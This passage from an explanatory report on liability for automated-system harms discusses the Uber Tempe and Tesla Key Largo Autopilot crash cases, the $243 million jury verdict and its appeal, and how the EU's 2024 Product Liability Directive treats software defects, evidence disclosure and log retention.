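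The investigators had nearly everything in the waterworks' list of records, including the software version and a sensor calibration from five days before the crash. The records explained the crash in detail but did not settle how to divide the blame. Matthias's responsibility gap does not fit, because Uber's engineers had chosen to delay braking and rely on the operator. Elish's moral crumple zone fits better, because the operator, the only person convicted, was at fault but worked in a system from which her employer had removed several protections. The software failed the tracking condition for more than five seconds. The tracing condition points to the engineers as well as the operator, because it requires at least one responsible person and does not excuse the others.

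### The verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which requires the driver to watch the road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two pedestrians, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts both sides accepted before trial. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet, but it gave no audible warning and did not apply its emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before the collision, Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert, without giving a cause. This shutdown would count as an orphan action under Georgiades's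 rule unless other data explained it.

McGee admitted he had not been looking. The junction was visible from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave him about 11 seconds at 62 mph. He had pressed the accelerator to exceed Autopilot's limit of 45 mph on that road, and the two sides disagreed about whether this had disabled emergency braking. He knew stopping at signs was his job, but testified that he expected the car to avoid hitting a parked vehicle.

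Data from earlier trips counted against both McGee and Tesla. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot. Tesla had recorded this misuse but had not significantly restricted his access to the system. It also let drivers use Autopilot on such roads, although its manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads.

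Tesla argued that the driver alone was responsible. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two of the four claims but allowed a trial on defective design and failure to warn. Stempel reported in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (2025) that McGee's admission did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

In August 2025, the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It awarded $129 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter (The Express Tribune, 2025). Tesla owes 33 per cent of the compensation, about $42.6 million, and all of the punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. McGee was not a defendant and does not have to pay his share under the verdict.

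The dispute was partly about crash data that Tesla repeatedly denied having and that a forensic expert for the plaintiffs then found, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that Tesla called this an honest mistake. Whatever the reason, victims cannot use a complete record if they cannot obtain it.

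In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, reports that in November 2026 the company was still urging the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash. The plaintiffs answer that the jury heard enough evidence that the car was defective and that Tesla had misled the driver.

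The appeal has also become a dispute about innovation. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce say in a brief that the verdict could stifle new products (Kang, 2026), while an association of plaintiffs' lawyers says that liability encourages safer ones. Both groups have an interest in the outcome, and one verdict cannot show which of them is right.

The jury held Tesla partly responsible but assigned the driver twice as large a share. About 82 per cent of what Tesla owes is punitive damages, so the total is a poor measure of how much of the harm the jury attributed to Tesla's design. Other juries may decide differently. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the jury found that Tesla bore no blame, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The driver in that case had been drinking and died in the crash.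 The plaintiffs were his estate and his two passengers, whereas Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders.

The Tempe and Key Largo cases involved different legal questions, so they do not show that American law has moved from blaming drivers to blaming companies. Prosecutors in Arizona had to decide whether anyone had committed a crime, while the Florida jury had to decide whether a manufacturer owed money. A finding of civil liability requires less proof than a criminal conviction, and a jury can divide responsibility among several parties.

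### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes manufacturers compensate people for harm from defective products, even if nobody was careless. It replaces a law from 1985 and explicitly states that software, including AI and cloud software, is a product. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

The waterworks' sensor maker, model developer and integrator could each be liable if their part of the system was defective. The water company could become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the system without the original manufacturer's control. Retraining the model might count as such a modification. The Directive does not make the supervisor liable, but national negligence or criminal law could.

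A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, its effect on other products and any ability to keep learning after sale. The Directive's introductory text counts some misuse as foreseeable, such as a machine's user losing concentration. A manufacturer that relies on constant human attention would therefore have a weaker defence if it argued only that the user should have paid attention. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that arise after sale from software updates, or from a lack of necessary safety updates, if these are within their control.

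The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. The Directive makes this easier in several situations:

| Situation | Effect |
|---|---|
| The claimant presents a plausible case | The court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds |
| The defendant fails to disclose that evidence | The court presumes a defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The court presumes a defect |
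| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The court presumes a defect |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The court presumes whichever the claimant has shown to be likely |

The defendant can rebut each presumption. These rules would help a claimant whose opponent withheld crash data, but they apply less clearly to data that was never recorded. If the dosing model's developer had not logged the model version, it would have no record of the version to disclose. The introductory text covers part of this gap, since under it a product without legally required logging counts as breaking a mandatory safety rule.

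The Directive would also divide the payment differently from the Florida court, because it does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim when a third party, such as an inattentive driver, contributed to the harm. If a European court accepted the jury's $129 million figure, the manufacturer would owe the victims all of it instead of $42.6 million, and could then try to recover part from the driver. The total would still be lower than $243 million, because the Directive does not provide for punitive damages.

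The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Member states have to adopt national laws by the same date, and claimants need to check whether the country concerned has done so. If a country is late, its courts should interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as possible, but a victim generally cannot enforce the Directive against a private company. Negligence claims remain a matter for national law, since the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

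Victims have three years to sue once they know, or should know, of the harm, the defect and who is liable. Their right normally ends ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is much shorter. If each of the waterworks' 1,440 daily decisions produced 10 kilobytes of records, ten years of them would take up about 53 gigabytes. Deleting them after six months would save little storage and could destroy the only evidence that the operator had acted in time.
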